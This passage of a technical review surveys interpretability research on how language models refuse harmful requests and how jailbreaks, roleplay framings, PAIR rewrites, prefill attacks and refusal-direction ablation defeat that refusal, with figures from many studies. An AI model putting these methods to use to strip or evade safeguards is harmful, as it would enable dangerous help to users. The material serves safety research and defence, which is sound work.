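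The first result is stronger, because a general push toward declining would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret, since such a push might favor the word "No" however the model judged the request. Replication has been uneven. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33 percent of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B. An apparent effect of 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size.

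The choice of token at which a direction is measured can also distort the results. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured harm directions at the last token of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the token that ended the instruction explained the variation along the direction. If the harmful and harmless examples tend to end differently, a supposed harm direction may partly reflect how the sentences end. This is a bigger problem for the grouping result than for the steering test, because steering along a direction that reflected only sentence endings should not change whether the model classifies a request as dangerous.

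Separate directions for harm and refusal help researchers test whether cues switch refusal off. If a single direction carried both, a drop along it could mean either that the model did not represent the request as harmful or that it did but no longer refused. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested what the refusal signal in OLMo-3 depends on by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. Swapping only the harm direction transferred about a third of the full effect on refusal. Swapping as many as 16 dimensions of moral content transferred no more than that, although the same swap transferred two-thirds of the effect on the model's moral judgments. Refusal in OLMo-3 thus seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model represents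 about right and wrong. This fits the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where detected harm triggers refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and removing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral questions from 75 to 60 percent.

### Cones of refusal directions

Difference-in-means always produces a single direction, so it can't show whether others would work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimizer to search for directions. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The directions they found had fewer side effects than the difference-in-means direction, and the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 40 percent smaller on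 average.

The search also found whole regions of directions that control refusal. The researchers describe such a region as a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The $b_i$ are $N$ perpendicular directions, and the aim is for every mixture of them with non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ to control refusal too. If $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But as the number of dimensions grew, the worst directions in a cone became much less effective, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

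The directions in a cone may not be separate mechanisms. Two directions can be perpendicular in one layer and still affect each other later, because the layers in between mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one refusal direction reduced activity along a second, perpendicular one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if ablating either one left activity along the other unchanged at every layer they examined. They still found several refusal directions that came close to passing, although each new one tended to have less effect than the last. Removing more of them together steadily increased harmful compliance, as one would expect if each contributed separately to refusal.

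The researchers then checked whether an input could influence one of these independent directions. They optimized suffixes to reduce that direction in the model's activations, and these jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Text can therefore produce the effect without any edit to the model. But because the researchers optimized the suffixes for that effect, the result doesn't show that ordinary role-play or an unusual format works the same way.

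The example answers and refusals that guided the search came from models steered with the original difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues note that using the same targets throughout may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

The cones complicate any measurement of a single direction, because a framing could leave the usual refusal direction unchanged and weaken refusal through another. Young describes work on Llama-3-8B that suggests a middle position, in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller perpendicular directions adjusted it. One of the smaller directions represented role-play, a cue that often accompanies successful jailbreaks.

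### Different reasons for declining

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They calculated a separate direction for each set in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for missing information or ability.

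But steering along almost any of these directions had the same effect. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which each model initially refused half of the requests it should have refused and half of those it should have answered. In Gemma, strong steering raised both rates to at least 92 percent for every direction. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent because the model gained as many wrong refusals as right ones, so steering did not make it better at judging when to refuse.

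The choice of direction mostly changed the model's wording. A direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and one derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Dictionary features may explain this, since the 11 kinds of refusal shared a small core of features and each also had some of its own. This resembles the overlap that Son and colleagues found between refusal and abstention.

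Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent on requests that were incomplete, impossible for the model or addressed to it as a person. In a second test, on a pool of refused requests, removing the safety direction reversed only 2 to 14 percent of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 70 to 87 percent.

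The low figures in the second test are hard to reconcile with the strong effect on safety refusals in the first. At the least, the result of an ablation depends heavily on which requests went into the average. A direction that fails to remove refusal may be a poor estimate of a shared signal, so the failure alone doesn't prove that the model has a separate mechanism. Joad and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own interventions, which they use to test whether a direction is relevant, not to establish what causes refusal.

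### Backup features and failed removals

A model can also have safeguards that activate only when others fail. Joad and colleagues report that Prakash and colleagues found "hydra" features for refusal, which stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier refusal features. Young describes a related effect called self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a component that researchers have removed.

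Backups of this kind make a failed removal hard to interpret. The model may not have needed the removed part, or it may have relied on that part until the backup took over. Similarly, a feature that is dormant during ordinary refusals may still be able to cause one. The earlier features might be inhibiting the dormant ones, or the dormant ones might respond to a problem that the earlier ones normally handle first. Even if the earlier features do inhibit the dormant ones, this would happen inside the refusal mechanism, with no outside cue switching refusal off.

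The effect of removing the refusal direction varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson edited a refusal direction out of three chat models and tested them on new harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 57.5 percent to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100 percent to zero in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 90 to 47.5 percent.

In another version of the experiment, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the direction from OLMo-3's residual stream after a single layer instead of editing the weights. Unexpectedly, the model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78 percent. It switched from refusing to complying on 17 requests and from complying to refusing on 33. All the changed replies were coherent, and removing random directions changed none of them. The direction clearly affects whether the model refuses, but it doesn't act as a simple on-off switch at that layer.

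Many parts of the network can contribute to the refusal direction. In OLMo-3, the attention head with the largest share accounted for 11.7 percent of the heads' specific contribution to this direction, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. A single direction can therefore combine many influences, and removing it does little to show which of them a jailbreak changes.

### Reasoning models

The early experiments used models that begin their reply at once, so the decision to refuse had to form by the end of the prompt. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for the decision in four open reasoning models. Three had learned by imitating a larger model's output, a process called distillation. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had learned through reinforcement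 learning, which rewards good outputs, and its training included reasoning about safety policies.

The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. For each request they generated up to five chains of thought, and for each chain up to five answers. They scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, then compared how much the scores varied across all answers to a request and among answers that followed the same chain. If one chain always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across both chains and zero within each.

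In all four models, fixing the chain of thought greatly reduced the variation in outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete. Some requests led to refusal regardless of the chain. For those, the outcome may have been set before the reasoning began, or the reasoning may have led to the same conclusion every time.

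To locate the decision more precisely, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model continue from each point several times. They tested two of the models this way, using requests where different chains of reasoning had led to different outcomes. In a distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome, and opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could reliably lead to opposite outcomes. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. Training may explain this difference, but the Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B also differ in size, and the researchers chose these requests because the reasoning affected their outcomes.

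Reblitz-Richardson found further evidence that GPT-OSS-20B's decision to refuse or comply can still change in either direction during its reasoning. Supplying part of the reasoning for the model made it refuse 7 out of 7 harmless requests and comply with 6 out of 10 requests it had refused. In a repeat of the second test, it complied with 5 out of 10. These samples are small.

If reasoning shapes the decision to refuse, removing one direction should work less reliably and have more side effects, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found both. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models that answer immediately. It also typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 percent, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found little loss in most of their models. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, the average compliance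 score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and on the tokens used to find the direction.

The two studies' results differ most for GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the best single direction that kept the text coherent reversed only 4 percent of refusals on new requests. Removing another direction eliminated 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the model write incoherently. Yamaguchi and colleagues reported average compliance scores of 0.52 and 0.56 for their two versions of ablation. With the higher-scoring version, about 40 percent of the outputs never finished, and some of the reasoning looped or became gibberish. The finished outputs complied almost fully.

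The studies may disagree partly because their tests differed. Yamaguchi and colleagues had only 24 requests for this measurement and chose which layer to use partly on test data, which can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Reblitz-Richardson used a separate set of requests and excluded incoherent answers. The 4 percent figure is therefore good evidence that refusal is harder to isolate in GPT-OSS-20B than in the older chat models. It doesn't prove that no single direction can remove refusal, since the other study did raise compliance with one, though it seriously damaged the model in the process.

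### Open-weight models

Ablation requires access to a model's internals. People who use a model through a company's website can only send it text, so for them these experiments are mainly evidence about how refusal works. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and alter them. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent change to the parameters has exactly the same effect as ablating the direction while the model runs. The change requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and they estimated that the computing would cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

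They argued that removing the refusal direction did not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights, because further training on harmful examples could already undo refusal. Removing the direction was simpler and cheaper, however. Developers who release weights therefore can't count on refusal to stop someone who is willing to modify the model, even if it works well for everyone else. Llama 2's system prompt adds little protection, since anyone running a downloaded model can leave it out.

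Newer models are not always more resistant to direction-based removal of refusal than older ones. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open-weight models and found that, after removal, the newer one kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal. Differences in architecture may explain part of this spread, as may differences in training, since some developers now train models to resist ablation.

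Removing refusal doesn't give a model knowledge it lacked. Young cites a study in which removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 percent, while the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

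## Measurements of safety features during jailbreaks

Other researchers have measured safety features directly while unmodified models read jailbreaks. Their question is whether the framing itself holds those features down.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reported in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that jailbreaks lower the activity of specific refusal features in two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that features for particular harms help activate these refusal features. When they turned down the harm features, the refusal features weakened, and the probability that the reply would begin with "I" (the usual start of an apology) fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Turning down random features lowered it by 0.06 at most. A refusal feature can therefore become less active just because the model has stopped representing the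 harm, without anything inhibiting the refusal feature.

### Two kinds of silent feature

Swain and Dutta measured the input that activates each feature separately from the input that suppresses it, to try to tell whether a feature was less active because it had lost activating input or because other features inhibited it. They propose that presenting a request as fiction activates story features, which inhibit a safety feature that the request would otherwise activate.

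Suppose a feature becomes active when its net input exceeds 1. A plain harmful request supplies 5 and other features subtract 1, leaving 4, so the feature is active. In one rewrite of the request, the request still supplies 5, but story features subtract 4.5. In another, the wording hides the harm, so the request supplies only 0.5 and nothing subtracts from it. The net input is 0.5 in both rewrites, so the feature is inactive, but the first is a case of inhibition and the second is a case of missed recognition.

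They worked with five models and 86,157 prompts. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, labeled each reply as harmless, a refusal or harmful compliance. For each model they picked 50 candidate features that were more active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They then set each candidate to zero while the model answered up to 100 prompts it had refused. The share of refusals that turned into compliance is the feature's safety criticality, $\mathrm{SC}$. It reached 82.5 percent for one feature in Gemma 3 4B. The final score, which they call Counterfactual Activation Potential, multiplies three parts:

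$$\mathrm{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\cdot z_\gamma(f)\cdot \mathrm{SC}(f)$$

Here $z_\alpha$ and $z_\gamma$ are the feature's drive and suppression on refused prompts, in standard deviations above or below the average for that model's validated features. The researchers chose a product so that a feature would score high only if it had strong drive, strong suppression and a large effect on refusal.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature has above-average drive and suppression, because the score is a product and two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. One Gemma 3 4B feature is below average in both drive (−0.72) and suppression (−0.68), but with a criticality of 0.717 it scores 0.353 and is the top feature in that model's before-and-after results. A feature's separate measurements are therefore more informative than its rank.

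The standard for validating a feature is also low. A candidate passed if zeroing it flipped a single refusal, and 78 to 100 percent of candidates passed, depending on the model. If zeroing a random feature changed the outcome on 1 percent of prompts by chance, a random feature tested on 100 prompts would have a 63 percent chance of passing. Swain and Dutta give no pass rate for random features. The ten top-scoring features in Qwen3 8B would pass a stricter standard, though, since zeroing them flipped 22 to 54 percent of refusals.

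The results from the three chat models deserve more weight than those from the two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, because "refusal" is a doubtful label for base models. Gemma 2 2B mostly continued the prompt as if it were the start of a web page. In one of the examples Swain and Dutta selected for the largest change in behavior, the normal and ablated replies are both news-like passages about a company accused of wrongdoing, and neither would help anyone do harm. Other language models agreed with Gemini on at least 93.6 percent of the labels for successful jailbreaks, but on as few as 85.6 percent of the refusal labels for Gemma 2 2B. Agreement between models also can't rule out mistakes they share.

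### One request before and after reframing

For the main comparison, Swain and Dutta used PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a refused request until the target model complies. The rewrites presented requests as fiction, technical documentation or educational material. In each chat model, the researchers then compared ten features between the refused prompt and its successful rewrite.

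The largest change was in Qwen3 1.7B, where one feature's average activity fell from 59.6 to 11.9, or 80 percent, while its suppression rose fourfold. In Qwen3 8B, the two top-ranked features lost 55 and 60 percent of their activity as their suppression more than tripled. The highest-ranked Gemma feature in the comparison lost 33 percent, with 2.3 times the suppression. Across all 30 features, activity and suppression usually moved in opposite directions:

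| | Suppression rose | Suppression fell |
|---|---|---|
| Activity fell | 19 features | 1 feature |
| Activity rose | 2 features | 8 features |

Inhibited refusal would produce this pattern, but so could missed recognition. The published results can't distinguish the two because they don't include each feature's drive on the rewritten prompt. A rewrite could activate more suppressors and also remove the signs of harm that had been driving the feature. There is some reason to suspect that PAIR removes these signs, because Chua and colleagues found that it sharply lowered the harm signal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B while the models read the prompt. Some rewrites may also have changed the request itself. In an example from Gemma 2 2B, a request to fabricate a news story became a request for an article about an openly fictional event.

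Suppression is also an incomplete measure of a feature's input, because it adds up the inhibitory connections and leaves out the excitatory ones. In Gemma 2 2B, it rose by a factor of 3.2 to 6.6 for all ten features tested, but only three lost activity. Three others became more active, one by 1,762 percent. Swain and Dutta attribute those increases to the rewritten prompts being longer and more elaborate, which activates features for document structure.

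The way they selected and averaged the data could exaggerate the falls. For each feature, they started from the refused prompts on which it was most active, and a feature at its peak will probably be less active on almost any other prompt. They also averaged activity over the whole prompt, so a longer rewrite could lower the average without any inhibition. For example, a feature with an activity of 50 on two tokens of a ten-token request averages 10. If the rewrite has 40 tokens and the feature responds just as strongly to the same two, it averages 2.5, which is a 75 percent fall. Longer prompts wouldn't explain why suppression, which they averaged in the same way, went up.

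Another problem affects features in a model's last layer, which include the one that fell by 80 percent and five of the six that fell in Qwen3 8B. The last layer's output at a token affects only the prediction of the next token, and during the prompt, the user has nearly always written that next token already. So most of the activity in such a feature's average could not have influenced the reply, and a fall in that average can't be what made the model comply. The feature's activity on the last token of the prompt and during the reply could matter, but the averages don't show that separately.

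The comparison also leaves out some of the features most relevant to the theory, namely the four highest-scoring features in Gemma 3 4B and the second, third and fourth in Qwen3 1.7B. Some features that refusal depends on did not weaken. The Gemma feature with 82.5 percent criticality became 16 percent more active under attack, and its suppression fell slightly, so the loss of that feature does not explain why the model complied. If the feature still promoted refusal on the rewritten prompts, this result fits outweighed refusal better than either of the other designs.

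The comparison included only successful rewrites, so it can't show whether failed ones suppress safety features just as much. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) included failed attacks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They counted the features in Llama 2 7B that lost more than half their activity between a harmless prompt and an attack, and found that the count did not predict whether the attack worked (a correlation of −0.127). This is weak evidence against suppression because only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded, and the harmless prompts were often about unrelated topics, such as photosynthesis, so the features that lost activity may have had nothing to do with safety.

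### Turning up the suppressors

In their most convincing experiment, Swain and Dutta amplified a safety feature's suppressors on prompts the model had refused. They applied the multiplier from the last token of the prompt onward, and larger multipliers had a larger effect.

| Change | Safety feature's activity | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
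| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

The request stays the same, so a disguise can't explain the change. This suggests that refusal can be inhibited in these models even when they recognize the request as harmful.

This doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks work mainly by suppressing safety features. PAIR raised the suppression of the top-ranked features about two to four times, and multiplying the suppressors by two or four flipped only 9 to 18 percent of refusals. A real jailbreak may suppress many safety features together, which would have a larger effect than suppressing one. The suppressors also affect other parts of the model. For example, a story feature might inhibit a safety feature and separately make the model more likely to continue a story. To check for this, the researchers could have amplified the suppressors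 while holding the safety feature at its normal level. If refusals still flipped, suppression of the safety feature would not be the cause.

Restoring a single safety feature mostly failed to bring refusals back. In Gemma 2 2B, Swain and Dutta took 182 successful rewrites and set one safety feature back to its activity on the original prompt. Refusal returned in 27 cases, or 14.8 percent. One of these features had flipped 82.4 percent of refusals when zeroed, but restoring it never brought a refusal back. Turning the suppressors down on jailbroken prompts also rarely worked. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features together, so losing one can prevent it but restoring one isn't enough. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the rewrites also strengthened the model's tendency to comply. The model was also a base model, so it is unclear what a restored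 refusal would have consisted of.

Even if framings do inhibit these features, that doesn't show that refusal is on by default. The researchers selected features that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, and both a triggered and a standing refusal signal would meet that criterion. Checking whether the features still have strong drive on harmless prompts would distinguish the two. The only evidence on this is indirect. Swain and Dutta trained a probe to tell harmless prompts from refused ones in Gemma 2 2B, and its average weight was higher for drive (0.255) than for suppression (0.147). So harmless prompts may differ from harmful ones more in what drives these features than in what inhibits them, which would fit a triggered refusal. However, this result comes from a base model, and the measure of drive already includes some of the suppressors' effect.

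The hybrid design, in which harm triggers the safety features and the framing then inhibits them, therefore explains these results at least as well as a default does.

### Roleplay and the start of the reply

Chowdhury and colleagues, who did not use a feature dictionary, placed harmful requests, still plainly visible, inside four roleplays with professional settings, such as a military briefing or a historical case study. They tested four chat models on two sets of requests. The roleplays reduced refusal rates from 41–99 percent to 0–10 percent, depending on the model and the set.

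They measured the contrast between average activations on the harmful requests and on their matched harmless versions. If $r$ is the contrast for plain requests and $\delta$ the contrast for the same requests inside a roleplay, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means that the roleplay left the contrast at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains along that direction. The researchers calculated it over the tokens of the request and again over the template tokens that open the reply. In the late layers of the three models where some refusals survived the roleplay, the scores on one set of requests were:

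| | At the request | At the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay ended the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones at the request, so the scores there are evidence against missed recognition. The low scores at the start of the reply are evidence against the simplest form of outweighed refusal, in which the refusal signal keeps its full strength. Something weakens the signal between these two points, and Chowdhury and colleagues call the link between them a safety relay.

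Both halves of this argument have weaknesses. The paired requests differ in wording as well as harmfulness, so a model that responded only to the wording would also show some contrast at the request. A transformer also reads from left to right, so instructions that come after the request can't change its activations on the request's tokens, and some of the preservation was therefore inevitable. At the start of the reply, most of the weakening occurred even when the model went on to refuse, so a score below 0.3 was enough for refusal in those cases. The difference associated with the jailbreak's success or failure is smaller, between about 0.3 and 0.1. That difference persisted when the researchers used a common reference direction and left out roleplays with few surviving refusals.

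For most models, the plain prompts also included a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked. Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the message is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

When the researchers added the missing part of the contrast back at the start of the reply, the best settings restored refusal in every case where the roleplay had removed it. However, they built and tested these edits on the same requests, and the effect was uneven. In Qwen3 14B, the edit raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points under one roleplay and by 0.2 under another. A related edit, which reversed the average effect of the scenario text, also raised refusal of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 in Gemma, so it may simply have overpowered the models' tendency to comply.

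A more specific edit in the Llama model is better evidence. The researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with the outputs those heads produce without the scenario text. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusal of harmless requests hardly changed. A general push toward refusal should have affected harmless requests too. The result is consistent with the model detecting harm and triggering a refusal, but the scenario keeping that refusal from reaching the reply, much as the optimized suffix studied by Arditi and colleagues drew attention away from the harmful instruction. However, the harmless requests are an imperfect comparison, because the roleplay had already reduced the share of useful replies to 14.3 percent.

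We still don't know what the three heads respond to. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analyzing it, but the effects changed with the wording of the instructions. The researchers also didn't identify a mechanism that carries the harm signal to the reply. So we can't tell from the roleplay results whether the framing inhibits a refusal signal or the signal never arrives.

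### No single part of the roleplay is a switch

A roleplay is several cues at once. Chowdhury and colleagues divided theirs into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer, then tested every combination. These are the averages for three models:

| Parts included | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
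| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part has little effect alone and a much larger effect when combined with others. This fits poorly with the idea that one learned cue, such as "this is fiction", turns refusal off. It fits a model that refuses until the balance between refusal and compliance passes a threshold. For example, if refusal leads compliance by 2 and each part narrows the gap by 1.2, any two parts are enough to produce compliance, but one isn't. The parts could narrow the gap by weakening refusal or by strengthening compliance, so the table alone doesn't favor one design over another.

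Two of the rows suggest that ending refusals is not the same as producing harmful answers, and that explicit instructions about the output help produce them. The refusal rate was about 24 percent for both persona with scenario and scenario with instructions, but harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the instructions. Without them, more of the replies were neither refusals nor real help.

Language models also judged these replies, and they marked 9,302 of the 58,496 judgments in the full set, which included a fourth model, as uncertain. Even if all the uncertain labels were wrong in the way least favorable to the finding, adding the instructions to a scenario would still raise harmful compliance by 17.9 points. The smaller differences might not hold under that assumption.

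### Signals that return during the reply

The persona attack that Chua and colleagues measured lowered only the refusal signal, which agrees with the roleplay results. With PAIR, the harm signal fell and the refusal signal stayed active, yet the models complied. This is hard to reconcile with Coalson and Hong's finding that six jailbreaks all lowered activity along the refusal direction, and with a simple reading of Swain and Dutta's finding, in which PAIR works by suppressing features that promote refusal.

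The two PAIR results may differ because they measure different things. Swain and Dutta found that the outputs of the top-scoring features in Qwen3 8B point away from the refusal direction, toward the average activations of successful jailbreaks. Such features could weaken while the refusal direction stays active. Their orientation also makes them odd candidates for the features that produce refusal, even though zeroing them makes the model comply.

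Chua and colleagues also tracked the signals through the first 32 tokens of the reply. Under both the persona attack and PAIR, the harm and refusal signals became strong again while the model was writing harmful text. The signals recovered only partly when an attack disguised the request as code. The researchers measured each attack's signal at the token where it peaked, so the recovery may have been brief. But if a model keeps complying while its refusal signal is strong, the refusal has been outweighed, even if the framing weakened that signal before the reply began. The puzzle jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a similar sequence.

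## Experiments that fix the first words of a reply

Roleplay and PAIR change the request, so the model may interpret it differently. A prefill attack keeps the request the same and sets only the first words of the reply. Those words come after the request, so they can't change the activations computed for it. The attack therefore can't work by hiding the harm in the request, and the remaining explanations are that refusal is inhibited or outweighed.

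Prefilling also has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles and enforcing a format such as JSON. Claude 4.6 models reject prefills, but anyone running an open-weight model can still set the first words of its replies.

### Why the opening matters

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how much of a model's safety depends on the first words of its reply. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The chat version of Llama began 96.1 percent of its replies with one of two stock apologies, and the chat version of Gemma began 96.7 percent with a single phrase.

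The researchers then made the base models start their replies with refusal phrases like these. Depending on the phrase, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent in Llama, and from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent in Gemma. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing only the first few tokens, which Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment.

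To find out whether chat models are aligned in this shallow way, they took harmful answers from a jailbroken model and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token $k$:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$. The divergence $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterward, so the chat model predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as the base model did.

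The models' behavior fit this measurement. When the researchers fixed the start of the reply to the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases. The rate rose to 51.5 percent with 10 tokens and 57.0 percent with 40. Most of the increase came from the first 5 tokens, but many replies were still not harmful after 40, so safety training also had some effect later in the reply.

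A simple product shows why training might stop at the opening. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\cdot P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training reduces the probability of the first token $h_1$ to zero, the probability of the whole harmful answer is zero, even if the rest would follow $h_1$ with certainty. Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training data do little to make the rest less likely after $h_1$. People who write example replies don't start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

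*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how much each token contributes to learning. Tokens that the model already predicts with confidence contribute little. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both refusals and harmful answers. Training on whole refusals would therefore mostly change how the model predicts their first few tokens.

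Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each later token. If the model assigns a token a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, the effect of a training step on that prediction is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ this factor is 0.14. But the measured probabilities were only around 0.5, which gives a factor of 1 and therefore no reduction. The measurements support the general idea, but the proof doesn't establish how strong the effect is in real models.

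Training can extend alignment beyond the first few words of a reply. Qi and colleagues did this by training a model to recover from harmful openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, at token positions 20 to 100, a staged training method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training.

### Bringing refusal back under a prefill

Shallow alignment describes where refusal fails, but not whether the prefilled words inhibit it. Kwon investigated this with 100 harmful requests and one short, agreeable opening. Most of the internal experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B, but the attack also worked on other chat models:

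| Model | Refusal without prefill | Refusal with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 100% | 15% |

A probe at the last token of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with, and 0.055 to harmless requests. The prefill comes after that token, so it could not have changed these scores. The scores indicate that the model represented the requests as harmful before the reply began.

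Kwon detected refusals by matching a fixed list of phrases, which can misclassify an evasive or garbled reply as compliance. To check for this, Kwon read a sample of 50 attacked replies from the 1.5B model. Of the 48 that didn't match a refusal phrase, 45 contained harmful content, so misclassification doesn't explain the collapse in refusals.

With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. The harm score predicted refusals only moderately well. In a random pair of one refused and one accepted request, the refused one had the higher score 63 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the layer. This pattern could reflect either a contest, in which a stronger harm signal is harder to overcome, or inhibition, because a fixed amount of inhibition is less likely to cancel a stronger signal.

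Kwon next tried to restore refusal by adding a harm direction to the model's activations during the attacked reply. Adding it over the first half of the reply brought refusal back to 42 percent, about the same as adding it over the whole reply (41 percent). Adding it over the second half brought refusal to only 6 percent, even at double strength.

However, the "first half" included the prefilled words, and the edit's effect depended on changing them. When Kwon added the direction only to the tokens the model generated itself, refusal stayed at 3 percent or less. So the edit may have worked by disrupting the prefilled words rather than by replacing a signal that the prefill had removed. At the same strength, the edit restored refusal in 86 percent of cases after a very short prefill, but in only 6 to 12 percent after a longer one that committed the model more firmly.

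Random directions of the same size also restored some refusals. In a separate comparison, the harm direction restored 48 percent and 24 random directions restored 14 percent on average, though individual ones ranged from 0 to 60 percent. The harm direction kept its advantage over the random average on new requests (42 against 13 percent), so harm information seems to contribute something, but part of the effect comes from disturbing the model at that point.

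Kwon replaced the residual stream at the start of the reply with its average on harmful requests, and refusal returned in every case. Replacing it with the average on harmless requests had the same effect. Interrupting the continuation was apparently enough to make the model refuse again.

In a stricter test of transplanting the model's own refusing state, Kwon averaged the activations early in the reply when the model refused normally, subtracted the average under attack, and added the difference to attacked replies. The vector, computed from 260 requests, restored refusal for 74 percent of 100 others, while a random vector of the same size restored none. It raised the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prefill only slightly, from 12 to 18 percent. In Phi-3-mini, the transplant restored refusal for 69 percent of requests, compared with 2 percent for a random vector.

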